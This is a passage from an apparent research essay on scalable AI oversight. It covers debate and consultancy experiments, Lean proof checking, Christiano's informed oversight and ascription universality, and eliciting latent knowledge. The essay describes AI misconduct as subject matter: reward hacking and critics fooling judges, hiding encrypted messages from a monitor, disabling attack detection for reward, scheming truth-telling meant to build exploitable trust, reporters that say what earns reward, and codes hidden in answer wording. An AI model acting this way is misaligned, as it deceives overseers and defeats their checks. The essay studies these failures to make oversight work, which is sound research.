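| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but modest. A coin toss would get 50%, and the debate group started well below that, so part of the gain could come from people giving up a wrong belief without learning the right one. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements held with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. These figures are too low for an overseer who needs high reliability to count such questions as checkable.

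Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps model judges, using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. A stronger model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. They averaged the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so that a judge couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, judges tended to repeat an objection without testing it. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky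 and colleagues acknowledged that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Nobody trained the debaters in these experiments to beat their particular judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded the model whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they trained the model to act as critic too, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers.

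But the critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not there was anything to criticize. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also cut off explanations that might have been useful. The judge reports which side convinced her, and training can teach a critic to be convincing even when it is wrong. So a finding that judges can check some class of claims holds for the models tested, but may not hold for a model that has since been trained extensively against the same check.

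### Machine-checked proof and the October 2026 release

A program can check a formal proof, so the overseer doesn't need to follow it. A mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from the ones before. It rejects a wrong proof however persuasive the proof is. The overseer still has to trust the program and understand the statement.

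On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a version in the proof assistant Lean. An overseer can use Lean to confirm those formal theorems even when proving them is far beyond her ability, but she needs experts and a great deal of time to check the rest.

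The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the two related manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that outside mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

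A complete Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, someone might formalize the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" to include all odd numbers. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Smaller mismatches are fairly common even in careful work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked one of their debate theorems in Lean, but the formal version draws its random numbers from a different source and has different constants from the printed protocol. They advised readers to trust the formal constants if unsure. So a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which may take expertise but is much less work than checking the proof.

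Lean can check that a theorem is true, but not whether someone has already proved it. In an earlier episode, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

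A successful check also doesn't show that the model had the answer before anyone asked. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of heavy computation, so the model may well have worked out the proofs during that time. Likewise, a fault that the engineer finds in a quick patch is accessible to her by this criterion even if the model missed it.

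## Accessible as what amplified humans could work out

Under the amplified-judgment criterion, information is accessible if people with enough organized help could derive it. The help may come from other people, copies of the overseer, or models she delegates to. In the patch example, settling the quick and slow patches takes 8,600 hours in total, so fifteen engineers with 600 hours each could settle all 700 if they lose little time dividing up the work.

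More engineers could not determine whether any of the 300 irreproducible patches failed, but the team could still be as well informed about them as the model is. Suppose the model has learned from other code that patches of a certain kind are faulty 30% of the time. If the engineers can work out the same 30% for the same reasons, the model knows nothing about such a patch that they don't. A claim can therefore fail the checking criterion while the model's evidence about it meets the amplified-human criterion.

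Christiano called a precise version of this idea ascription universality. He wanted it because of a problem with rewards.

### The informed oversight problem

An overseer who trains an agent by rewarding good actions has to be able to recognize them. In the informed oversight problem, the agent knows something about an action that the overseer doesn't, so she may reward it when she would have penalized it had she known.

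The overseer can face this problem even if she is much more intelligent than the agent. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a novel-writing system that could plagiarize an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The overseer would see the copying at once if she had both books side by side. But the system needs to find only one book to copy, and she might have to search a library to identify it.

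In their other example, system A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to ensure that A isn't hiding messages for system C in the lowest-order bits of each image, which ought to be random. A encrypts its messages with C's public key, and only C has the private key. B can't distinguish an encrypted message from random bits, however clever B is. B would need to see how A produced the picture, because A's computation contains the message before encryption.

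The stakes are higher when the agent's job is security. Suppose an overseer rewards an AI system whenever her computer appears not to have been attacked. The system could earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. To penalize this, she needs the information the system has about its own action.

One commenter asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just give a low reward to any action she didn't understand. He replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that could never take them would lose out to agents that could. He also doubted that there is a neat line between actions we understand and actions we don't, since we can foresee only some of any action's consequences. If the overseer accepts an action because similar ones have worked before, the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why the earlier ones only appeared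 to work.

Christiano argued that a sufficiently informed overseer solves the problem. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, and let the overseer's reward for a be her expectation of U(a). If training works, the agent chooses whichever action gets the higher reward, so if it chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer expects a₁ to be better. If we would trust her expectation over the agent's and over our own, we should expect a₁ to be better too. The argument works only if she knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and ascription universality is an attempt to define this condition.

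The argument covers only actions the overseer gets to reward. An agent might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then turn on its users. It may have no thought of doing this during training, so an overseer who knew everything the agent knew at that point could still miss the danger.

### How ascription universality works

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* compares a question-answering system A, such as a debate or a large team of humans, with another computation C, such as a trained model. The goal is to be able to say that A is better informed than C.

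We find out what A believes by asking it. If we ask A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we ascribe that belief to A. This test suits A because anyone who wants to use A as an overseer needs its knowledge to appear in its answers. The test would work poorly for a liar, or for someone who speaks only Spanish and is asked in English.

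C may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly, so we can't rely on its answers in the same way. Christiano therefore allowed many ways of ascribing beliefs to it. We could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is roughly the value of a turn). We could also ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 when given the number 97, and would have output 0 if 97 had been composite, then in some sense it knows that 97 is prime. Christiano was not sure that this could be made precise, since 97 could not have been composite. We may also ascribe several sets of beliefs to the same computation, for example if it answers differently in Spanish and in English. Christiano required A to do at least as well as every set of beliefs that some reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

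The definition of "better informed" should not require A's estimate of every quantity to be closer to the truth, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives a probability of 1/6 that it landed on 4. Someone who has learned, correctly, that the number is even gives 1/3, which is further from the truth.

Christiano instead asked whose estimate a third party would trust. Write E₁ for A's expectations, E₂ for those ascribed to C, and E for the expectations of whoever is making the comparison. E₁ dominates E₂, from the viewpoint of E, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ

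E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The left side is the judge's best estimate of X after learning some fact Φ about what A and C believe. The right side is what the judge then expects A's estimate of X to be. The equation requires the two to be equal for every such Φ. Suppose the judge learns that A gives a patch a 70% chance of being faulty and that C gives it 40%. If A dominates C, the judge's estimate should also be 70%. If learning C's estimate would move the judge to 60%, then C's belief reflects something that A has not taken into account.

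"Nice" means roughly that the property is simple to define and can be confirmed from finitely many approximate values from the two sets of beliefs. Christiano added this condition because X may depend on what A or C believes, which can lead to a paradox of self-reference. He wasn't certain it was the right condition.

Dominance also depends on how a system arrives at its beliefs. One program might carefully calculate a number while another outputs the same number because it was written into the code. A judge who knows how each program works may trust only the first.

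No fixed A can dominate every computation, because some larger computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore used a family of systems, written A[C], in which A gets more resources when the computation C is more complex. The family is ascription universal, from a given viewpoint, if for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, an idealized version of HCH with a budget of kn steps might dominate one with a budget of n steps, for some constant k above 1.

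In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. A might be a debate between perfect players, and the hope is that an n-round debate would dominate anything a fast computation could believe with n − 1 alternations between "there is" and "for every". In the practical version, A may also use C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share weights and activations with that network throughout training. The hint could be very valuable. In the cat pictures example, an overseer with access to A's internal computation might find the message before it was encrypted. Christiano did not expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealized counterpart was. Even if HCH or debate were universal in the ideal case, he thought making either practical would take further ideas.

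### Recovering a predictor's axioms

To see what universality demands, Christiano considered computations that search over programs until they find one, f, that correctly answers historical questions, and then run f on new questions. We expect f's beliefs to be fairly accurate because the search selected it for making good predictions. Christiano asked whether HCH could reach beliefs that are just as good.

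In the easiest case, f makes a short series of deductions from given facts and some axioms. One of Christiano's axioms is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions, but it also needs a reason to believe the axiom, which it can get by applying Bayes' rule to the training data.

Suppose the data cover 20 of Bob's statements, of which 10 were lies. He twitched during 8 of the lies and 2 of the true statements. Compare the hypothesis that he twitches at 80% of lies and 20% of true statements with the hypothesis that he twitches half the time whatever he says. The data are more probable under the first by a factor of

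(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47.

If HCH initially gave the axiom a 10% chance against this alternative, it should now give it about 84%. If it started at 1%, it should now be at about 32%, and a second set of 20 statements with the same pattern would raise this to about 96%. Once HCH accepts the axiom, it can repeat f's deductions on new cases and reach the same conclusions.

This method fails if the data can't be used to distinguish two hypotheses. "This program's statements are true" and "this program's statements are true whenever someone can check them" give the same probability to every checked statement. The data therefore don't change their relative odds, and the only reason to favour the first is its greater prior plausibility. Relying on the prior is usually reasonable, but f might contain something like a scheming agent, which tells the truth to earn trust that it intends to exploit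 later. To dominate f, HCH would have to discover this plan, which a record of correct answers doesn't reveal.

### Alice and Bob as atoms

In Christiano's next case, f answers questions by running a physical simulation. HCH can again use f's past success as evidence that the simulation is accurate. But the simulation may model every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob, with no variable for whether Alice is smiling. Some reasonable procedure might still ascribe beliefs about Alice to f, and HCH would have to match them.

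Christiano proposed that HCH search for "bridging" hypotheses, which relate facts about atoms to facts that people can describe. One such hypothesis might identify a certain group of atoms as Alice's face and certain positions of those atoms as a smile. HCH has evidence for the hypothesis if it correctly accounts for many recorded facts about when Alice smiled, and more evidence if it also fits what people already know about faces. He hoped that finding such hypotheses wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because a simulation that explains many facts about people must already encode some of the correspondence.

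The hope is more plausible for smiles than for private thoughts. The data contain many observations of Alice's face but no direct observations of her thoughts, so HCH would have to choose a bridge to them mainly by its simplicity and how well it explains her behaviour. Christiano also had to assume that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to a simulation of atoms. If none would, HCH could ignore those beliefs and still count as universal.

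### A predictor that reasons in an alien way

Both kinds of reasoning above are familiar to people. Christiano also wanted a case in which the reasoning works but is strange to us, so he invented a program that forecasts by filling in a table of numbers, a matrix A. (This A has nothing to do with the question-answering system.)

The rows and columns correspond to true-or-false statements X(0), X(1) and so on, where X(0) is the one to forecast. The entry A(i, j) is meant to be the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, so A(i, i) is the probability of X(i) alone. Probabilities must satisfy certain constraints. For example, if X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) can't be larger than A(i, k). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that the expected square of any weighted sum of the statements can't be negative. Many matrices satisfy all the constraints.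 The program chooses the one with the largest determinant (equivalently, the largest log determinant) and outputs the entry A(0, 0).

A small case shows that this rule can give sensible answers. Let X(0) be "the stock market rises today". Let X(1) be something already known to be true, and let X(2) be "at least one share rises today", which X(0) implies. Write p for the probability of X(0) and q for that of X(2). The constraints fix the other entries, and the determinant is

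p × (q − p) × (1 − q).

The three factors are the probabilities that the market rises, that some share rises but the market doesn't, and that no share rises. They add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. The program therefore gives the market a one-third chance of rising. A person who knew only the logical connection between the statements might do the same.

Someone who knows what the rows mean can follow this, but HCH has only a program that manipulates a large table of unlabelled numbers and predicts well. HCH can easily learn that the (0, 0) entry gives good forecasts. To match everything one could ascribe to the program, HCH must also work out what the other rows stand for and whether to believe them.

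There is an argument that maximizing the determinant should tend to produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano didn't think a universal reasoner could count on having it. The argument might be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be far longer than the program. He also expected some good strategies to have no clean argument for why they work. So HCH would have to use the program's success to infer what its numbers mean.

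Christiano thought that a sufficiently sophisticated Bayesian probably could. "This program predicts well" is a complicated claim, because it includes a description of the whole program, so the Bayesian would look for a simpler explanation of its success. One candidate is that the rows stand for particular statements about the world and that the world tends to resemble high-determinant matrices. This would explain both why the program imposes those constraints and why its forecasts come true. Treating these as separate facts would probably make the explanation more complicated, and so less likely. He called the discussion "pretty speculative", partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that he could apply to the case.

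He was more optimistic about programs that design other programs. Suppose f designs a new method, g, based on good reasons to expect that g will work. If HCH already dominates f, it knows those reasons and can use them when trying to dominate g. He was most worried about opaque computation that "just works".

### Whether HCH could match Ramanujan

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose results often came to him in sudden flashes, is a human example of this worry. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses whether HCH could match an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as he did. Later mathematicians have proved almost all of his nearly 3,900 results, so the post treats explicit steps as enough to verify his work. But nobody since has reasoned in his style, and the post expresses doubt that breaking problems into explicit verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions behind his results.

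One puzzle that Ramanujan solved describes a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The task is to find x and n, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

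The solution x = 204 and n = 288 is easy to check, because the condition reduces to x² = n(n + 1)/2 and both sides equal 41,616. It can also be derived by rewriting the condition as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 gives whole-number solutions to equations of this form, and one of its fractions, 577/408, gives n = 288 and x = 204. HCH could presumably find this derivation. But the derivation doesn't explain how Ramanujan knew to try a continued fraction, or how he would approach the next problem, and HCH would need some substitute for that knowledge.

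HCH doesn't have to experience the same flashes of intuition. It may trust an intuition for its good record alone, just as it can accept the axiom about Bob. The requirement is harder to meet when the intuition also contains information about other matters that HCH can't test against the record. If a theorem-prover's sense that one theorem is true also reflects a hundred further facts about numbers, HCH has to know those facts too.

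One commenter on the post guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover and then reproduce its reasoning. He found this plausible but doubted that the computation required would stay within a constant multiple of the prover's own. HCH might first need a good theory of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, because the prover might be using an approximate version of one. If the prover takes a million steps and k is 10, HCH is allowed 10 million steps, but it would need about a trillion if the number of steps needed to understand a program grows with the square of its length. Someone else replied that a weaker standard might do for some purposes, under which HCH rejects any computation that it can't understand within kN steps. That might be safe, but it would discard the opaque methods that make some models useful.

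Another commenter on the same post thought Ramanujan's reasoning was not completely different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him too. This argument is useful if HCH can consult people like that, but it doesn't show that people without such intuitions could compensate by dividing the work more finely. A trained model's intuitions may also differ from any human's much more than Ramanujan's differed from other people's.

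### From whose viewpoint

Whether information counts as accessible depends on the judge, because dominance does. Christiano pointed out that a debate he judged might be universal from his viewpoint, but a debate judged by Alice could not be universal from his viewpoint unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. He wrote that engineers at Google might conclude that their AI system serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs might disagree.

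A commenter pointed out that this requirement is strong. Suppose the judge has thought of a random number and told nobody. A doesn't know the number, so the judge shouldn't defer to A about it, and A isn't universal from that judge's viewpoint. The commenter proposed requiring only that, once the judge knows A's estimate of X, learning more about the beliefs of A and C should not change the judge's estimate. Christiano replied with a counterexample. A knows that Z₀ is 10 and Z₁ is 20, and X is one of the two, but only the judge knows that it is Z₁. A's estimate of X is 15. If the judge learns what A believes about Z₁, the judge's estimate becomes 20. So A can fail the revised test only because it lacks a fact that the judge has. Christiano agreed that a better definition would relax the requirement.

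The dependence also complicates attempts to make HCH safer. Very complicated inputs might lead a person to behave badly, so Christiano wanted to show the humans in HCH only a limited range of inputs. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see larger inputs, so the restricted team knows less than an ordinary person and fails from that person's viewpoint. We could judge the team from the viewpoint of someone who knows less, but then we have to decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. For example, Christiano thought we should be pretty happy to have a proof that someone who knew little chemistry would expect the AI system to behave well, although the system might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

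### Which beliefs count

The requirement also depends on which ascriptions are reasonable, and Christiano regarded this as the least formal part of his definition. His guiding idea was that the ascription should not supply the difficult reasoning. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question should not get credit for knowing Fermat's Last Theorem.

One commenter asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano was willing to say that it does, or even that it has beliefs about which operations please God, because such arbitrary beliefs don't make it harder to dominate. C is hard to dominate only when it has done real work that makes its beliefs accurate. Another commenter had argued earlier that an agent's preferences can't in general be inferred from its behaviour unless one already knows how it departs from rationality, and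 he thought the same was true of beliefs. For example, a chess player who loses a bishop may have misjudged the position or may be letting a child win.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described how a bad system could pass. A system that is secretly trying to deceive its programmers could be replaced with an enormous table listing its output for every input. The table would be just as dangerous, but it would contain no hidden reasoning that anyone could ascribe a belief to. Hubinger didn't expect real AI systems to be giant tables, but he was concerned that training might do the dangerous optimization and leave its results in a model that doesn't itself optimize for anything. Christiano's definition can handle this if C includes the process that produced the model, but the overseer then has to understand the whole training process, and tools that made the finished model completely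 transparent might not be enough.

An alternative definition, closer to a definition of honesty, compares a system only with itself. The system's explicit reports must be at least as informative to us as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in some of his arguments. A simple weather program that reports all its information would pass, even if another model predicts the weather far better. Christiano's original definition would fail that program as an overseer for the better model.

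### Splitting the work

HCH is an idealization with unlimited copies, so we also need to know how much real helpers could do when each has limited time. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research group that worked on delegating questions, describes several ways to organize these helpers.

In iteration, helpers take turns. Write H for one helper, who sees the problem x, the number of turns left and the notes left by the previous helper. With three turns, the answer is

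H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost helper works first and starts with no useful notes. The last helper has no turns left and gives the answer. In recursion, each helper may instead pass parts of the problem to other helpers, who may do the same, up to a limit of n calls in total. HCH is recursion without this limit.

Iteration works only if each helper can read the notes and write new ones in the time available. Suppose a slow patch takes the engineer 20 uninterrupted hours, and each helper has one hour. If reading the notes takes 20 minutes and writing new ones takes 10, each helper adds half an hour of progress, and the patch needs 40 helpers. If understanding the work so far takes more than an hour, no number of helpers can finish the patch this way. Recursion avoids the long handovers if the patch splits into parts that can be understood separately, but some faults arise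 only from interactions between distant parts of a program. The positive results in *Supervising strong learners* all come from algorithmic tasks and don't show how often such faults occur.

Helpers in a large tree can also go wrong. Christiano worried that in a sufficiently large HCH, ideas that are good at spreading might take over parts of the tree, as harmful ideas sometimes spread among people. He proposed that HCH check its own work three times and take a majority vote. If each check has a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance of a corrupted majority is about 0.03% when the checks fail independently, but still 1% when the same input corrupts all three.

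Independence is harder to achieve when the helpers are models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research may produce more correlated outputs than human researchers do, because the agents share weights, data and training processes. It also predicts that training will leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and warns that people may combine correct pieces of research into an overconfident assessment of safety. An engineer who gave the slow patches to 20 copies of one model could have the same problem. If the model has never learned to recognize a certain kind of fault, all 20 copies will probably miss it, and their agreement would give her little reason to believe the patch was sound.

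## Accessible as what a model can be trained to report

If the engineer can't check a patch, she might still be able to train the model to tell her whether it is faulty. A reviewer of Christiano's 2020 essay restated his definition roughly as saying that information inside an AI system is accessible when there is a straightforward way to set up training that gives the system an incentive to communicate it reliably and accurately. The overseer needs correct answers only to the questions she trains on, and relies on transfer for the rest.

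To apply the criterion, she first produces as many correct labels as her budget allows and trains a reporter on them. She then tests the reporter on questions whose answers she knows but kept out of training, including some that are harder than the training questions. Finally, she repeats the training and test with a second model that lacks the information in question. Without this comparison, she could mistake information the model learned during this training for information it already had.

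### Teaching and eliciting

Suppose most of the 30 faults in the quick patches come from code that fails to release a file lock. A model that had not already learned this pattern could learn it from the labels and then find similar faults in other patches. The reporter would be useful, but its success would be poor evidence of what the model had learned before this training.

Suppose the trained reporter finds 80% of the faults in the withheld patches. If the comparison model, which has read very little code, also finds 80% after the same training, the labels probably taught both models what they needed. If it finds only 20%, the reporter drew on something it had learned before this training. It may have already worked out which patches were faulty, or it may just know enough about software to learn more from the same labels. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but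 the engineer can learn more by training on fewer labels. If ten labels work nearly as well as 300, they probably do little more than show the model what she is asking.

A commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a way to get many more labels. The trainer makes up the hidden facts first, builds a scenario from them, shows it to the predictor, and trains a translator to recover the facts from the predictor's internal state. The engineer could do this by planting faults in sound patches, but only the sorts of fault she can think of. The commenter added that the translator might combine information that the predictor had but couldn't put together itself. That would help the engineer if she just wants the answer, but it would mislead her if she wants to know what the predictor had worked out.

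Experimenters can control for teaching more tightly by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The fact was a secret word that the model hinted at, an encoded instruction that it followed, or the user's gender. To confirm that the models had the fact, the team tested them on tasks that required it. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the fact in their prompt, while ordinary models without it scored at or near chance.

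A weaker model then tried to guess each secret using various elicitation methods. Clues from the secret-keepers' internal activations usually improved its guesses. As a control, the same kind of clue from the original, untuned models did not help, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode before the secret was planted.

None of these methods involved training a reporter. The best of them used only text and succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a fact, and an overseer may not need to train anything to get that fact. But planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left such strong traces in the activations that the tools for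 reading them looked unrealistically effective on the secret word. Knowledge that a model acquires over long, varied training might be more spread out.

### The answer that earns the lowest loss

Christiano worried mainly that labels can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that gives whatever answer the trainer will reward. He started with a model M that reports only accessible facts, such as what Alice will say. A related model, M\*, uses M's machinery to explain what Alice is thinking. M\* needs extra machinery to put the explanation into words, so training that favours simple models will produce M unless something penalizes M.

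The trainer can require answers that are correct where she can check them and at least consistent and plausible where she can't. This seems an easy way to penalize M, which has no coherent account of Alice's thoughts, but a third policy, which Christiano called the instrumental policy, also meets the requirement. It treats every question as asking which answer would make the trainer happiest. M can answer that question because the trainer must be able to calculate the loss, which makes the loss an accessible fact.

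Write L(x, y) for the loss that the trainer assigns to answer y on question x, where lower is better. The instrumental policy outputs

argmin L(x, y), taken over all possible answers y.

No policy can get a lower loss on any question, because this one always picks the minimum. A real model has to estimate the loss, but if its estimates are never off by more than ε, its answer costs at most 2ε more than the best one. (It can underestimate the loss of the answer it picks by ε and overestimate the loss of the best answer by ε.)

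M\* matches the instrumental policy's loss only if the truth always looks best to the trainer. Christiano noted that the truth may sometimes look a little wrong to us, and in those cases the instrumental policy gets the lower loss. If the trainer never makes such a mistake, the two policies get the same loss, and she may have little control over which one training produces.

The human simulator is similar to the instrumental policy. It reports what a person would believe, while the instrumental policy reports what that person would reward. These usually coincide, but they can differ if, for example, an automatic test sets the reward and the person disagrees with the test.

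Christiano acknowledged that the argument was informal and might have gaps. A weak model may not understand the loss well enough to exploit it. Consistency checks also make it harder to invent answers, since the answers have to fit together, and people are not very good at lying. He still thought the basic idea was solid and expected the instrumental policy to do at least as well as M\* by the time models reach human level.

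### Two reporters for the patches

Suppose the engineer spends her 600 hours on the 300 quick patches and obtains a correct label for each. She then trains a reporter on the 30 faulty and 270 sound patches. She might get a direct translator, which reports the model's conclusion about each patch. She might instead get a reporter that predicts what she would find in two hours of work, and answers "no fault" if she would find nothing. Both reporters give the correct answer for all 300 patches.

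Two hours of work would not reveal a fault in any of the other 700 patches, so the second reporter answers "no fault" every time. It is right about 630 of them, or 90%, but misses all 70 faults. The direct translator finds all 70 if the model contains that information.

Withholding some of the quick patches for a test won't help, because the second reporter is right about those too. She could label 200 quick patches for training and spend the remaining 200 hours labeling ten randomly chosen slow ones for a test. There is a 34% chance that none of the ten is faulty, in which case the second reporter passes. Otherwise it misses at least one fault, and she learns that something is wrong.

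But the test can't catch a more sophisticated reporter that predicts what she would find given unlimited time. That reporter is right about every slow patch and answers "no fault" only for the 300 irreproducible ones, which no amount of work would settle, so it misses the remaining 30 faults. Harder test questions can rule out cruder forms of simulation, but the test can only include questions the engineer is able to label.

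### Simplicity and computing cost

If several reporters fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on what else it favours. Training may favour simple models, meaning those with a short description. This appears to help the instrumental policy, which needs only M and a short instruction to replace one question with another, whereas M\* needs a full translation from M's representation of the world into human terms.

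Selecting for models that use less computation may encourage honesty. Christiano pointed out that the instrumental policy seems to do unnecessary work, since it first figures out what is true and then decides what to say. Just reporting the truth would take slightly less computation, provided the trainer had arranged for honest answers to get the lowest loss. He didn't see how to exploit this on its own. Favouring simple models seems to be important for learning well, and a developer who instead favoured the model that used the least computation might end up with a worse one.

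A commenter doubted that the saving was large. A model told to "respond honestly" must still decide which true statements to make, how precise to be, and what explanation and caveats to include, so both policies have to work out something about what the trainer wants to hear. The commenter guessed that M\* would usually still be faster, since it chooses only among honest answers. The difference should be smaller if the overseer asks only for "fault" or "no fault", because an honest reporter then has none of these choices to make.

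The argument that honesty takes less computation also assumes that the dishonest reporter works out the truth first, but a human simulator might not need to. To predict what the engineer would find in a patch, it might only have to look for the few signs she would look for, which could take much less computation than tracing how messages between two machines interacted. So whether honesty takes less computation probably varies from question to question, and the saving may disappear where the model understands much more than the overseer does.

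Christiano considered several other ways to favour honesty. If weak models answer honestly, an earlier version of a model might help check whether the next has suddenly switched to saying what earns reward. Two models that have to agree on a story without communicating might settle on the truth because it is easiest, though he thought this unlikely to work. He was also sceptical of keeping a model ignorant of its training, since a capable model might work it out.

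### Rewarding something other than correct labels

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded that its baseline strategy, training the reporter on questions that people can answer, was insufficient, and it offered prizes for better strategies. *ELK prize results* describes 197 submissions, for which ARC awarded a total of $274,000, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

Suppose the camera shows the same picture in two worlds, but the diamond is safe in just one. Only a direct translator's answers would differ between them. One family of proposals uses this difference. The trainer could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

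But a dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. It works out which possible worlds a person would think fit the picture, uses arbitrary details of the state to pick one, and describes it. Its answers vary with the state, but the variation has nothing to do with what happened. The Alignment Research Center argued that wherever the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomized version is too.

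For the irreproducible patches, such a reporter might answer "fault" 10% of the time, because the engineer knows that about 10% of patches are faulty. It would flag about 30 of the 300, and on average only three of those would be faulty. It would be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always answering "no fault". The engineer couldn't see this difference in accuracy, and a reward for varied answers would favour the less accurate reporter.

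Other proposals reward answers that are useful to a second AI system, for example in guessing the predictor's internal activations, since random answers should be hard to use. However, the reporter could hide a message in its choice of words, or develop a shared code with the second system and use it for questions that people can't judge. If 10% of 300 patches are faulty, truthful answers about whether each patch is faulty carry only about 141 bits, because most of the answers are "no fault". A code that uses the two answers equally often can carry 300 bits, so rewarding usefulness may favour the code.

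Several contestants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that people's observations don't constrain some facts, such as events on the dark side of the moon. A trainer can avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but her observations may also leave open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, which is what she most wants to ask about. This counterexample assumes that the reporter can efficiently hide a message in a consistent story. ARC regarded that as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that only a counterexample relying on it could defeat.

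A different proposal uses continuity. A trainer could penalize answers that switch suddenly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting a screen in front of the camera, and takes one second to do it the first time, half a second the next, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the robbery has hardly changed, while the direct translator keeps reporting a theft. To apply the penalty, the trainer would have to define a small change in the world, and measuring it by the change in the predictor's internal state can fail. For example, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to one would barely alter its state but would greatly alter the world it describes.

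These counterexamples describe models that training could produce, but they don't show that it would produce them. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC reported a failure case for every training strategy it had thought of so far, but acknowledged that such cases might not come up in practice. Experiments can provide some evidence of how often they do.

### Learning from bad labels

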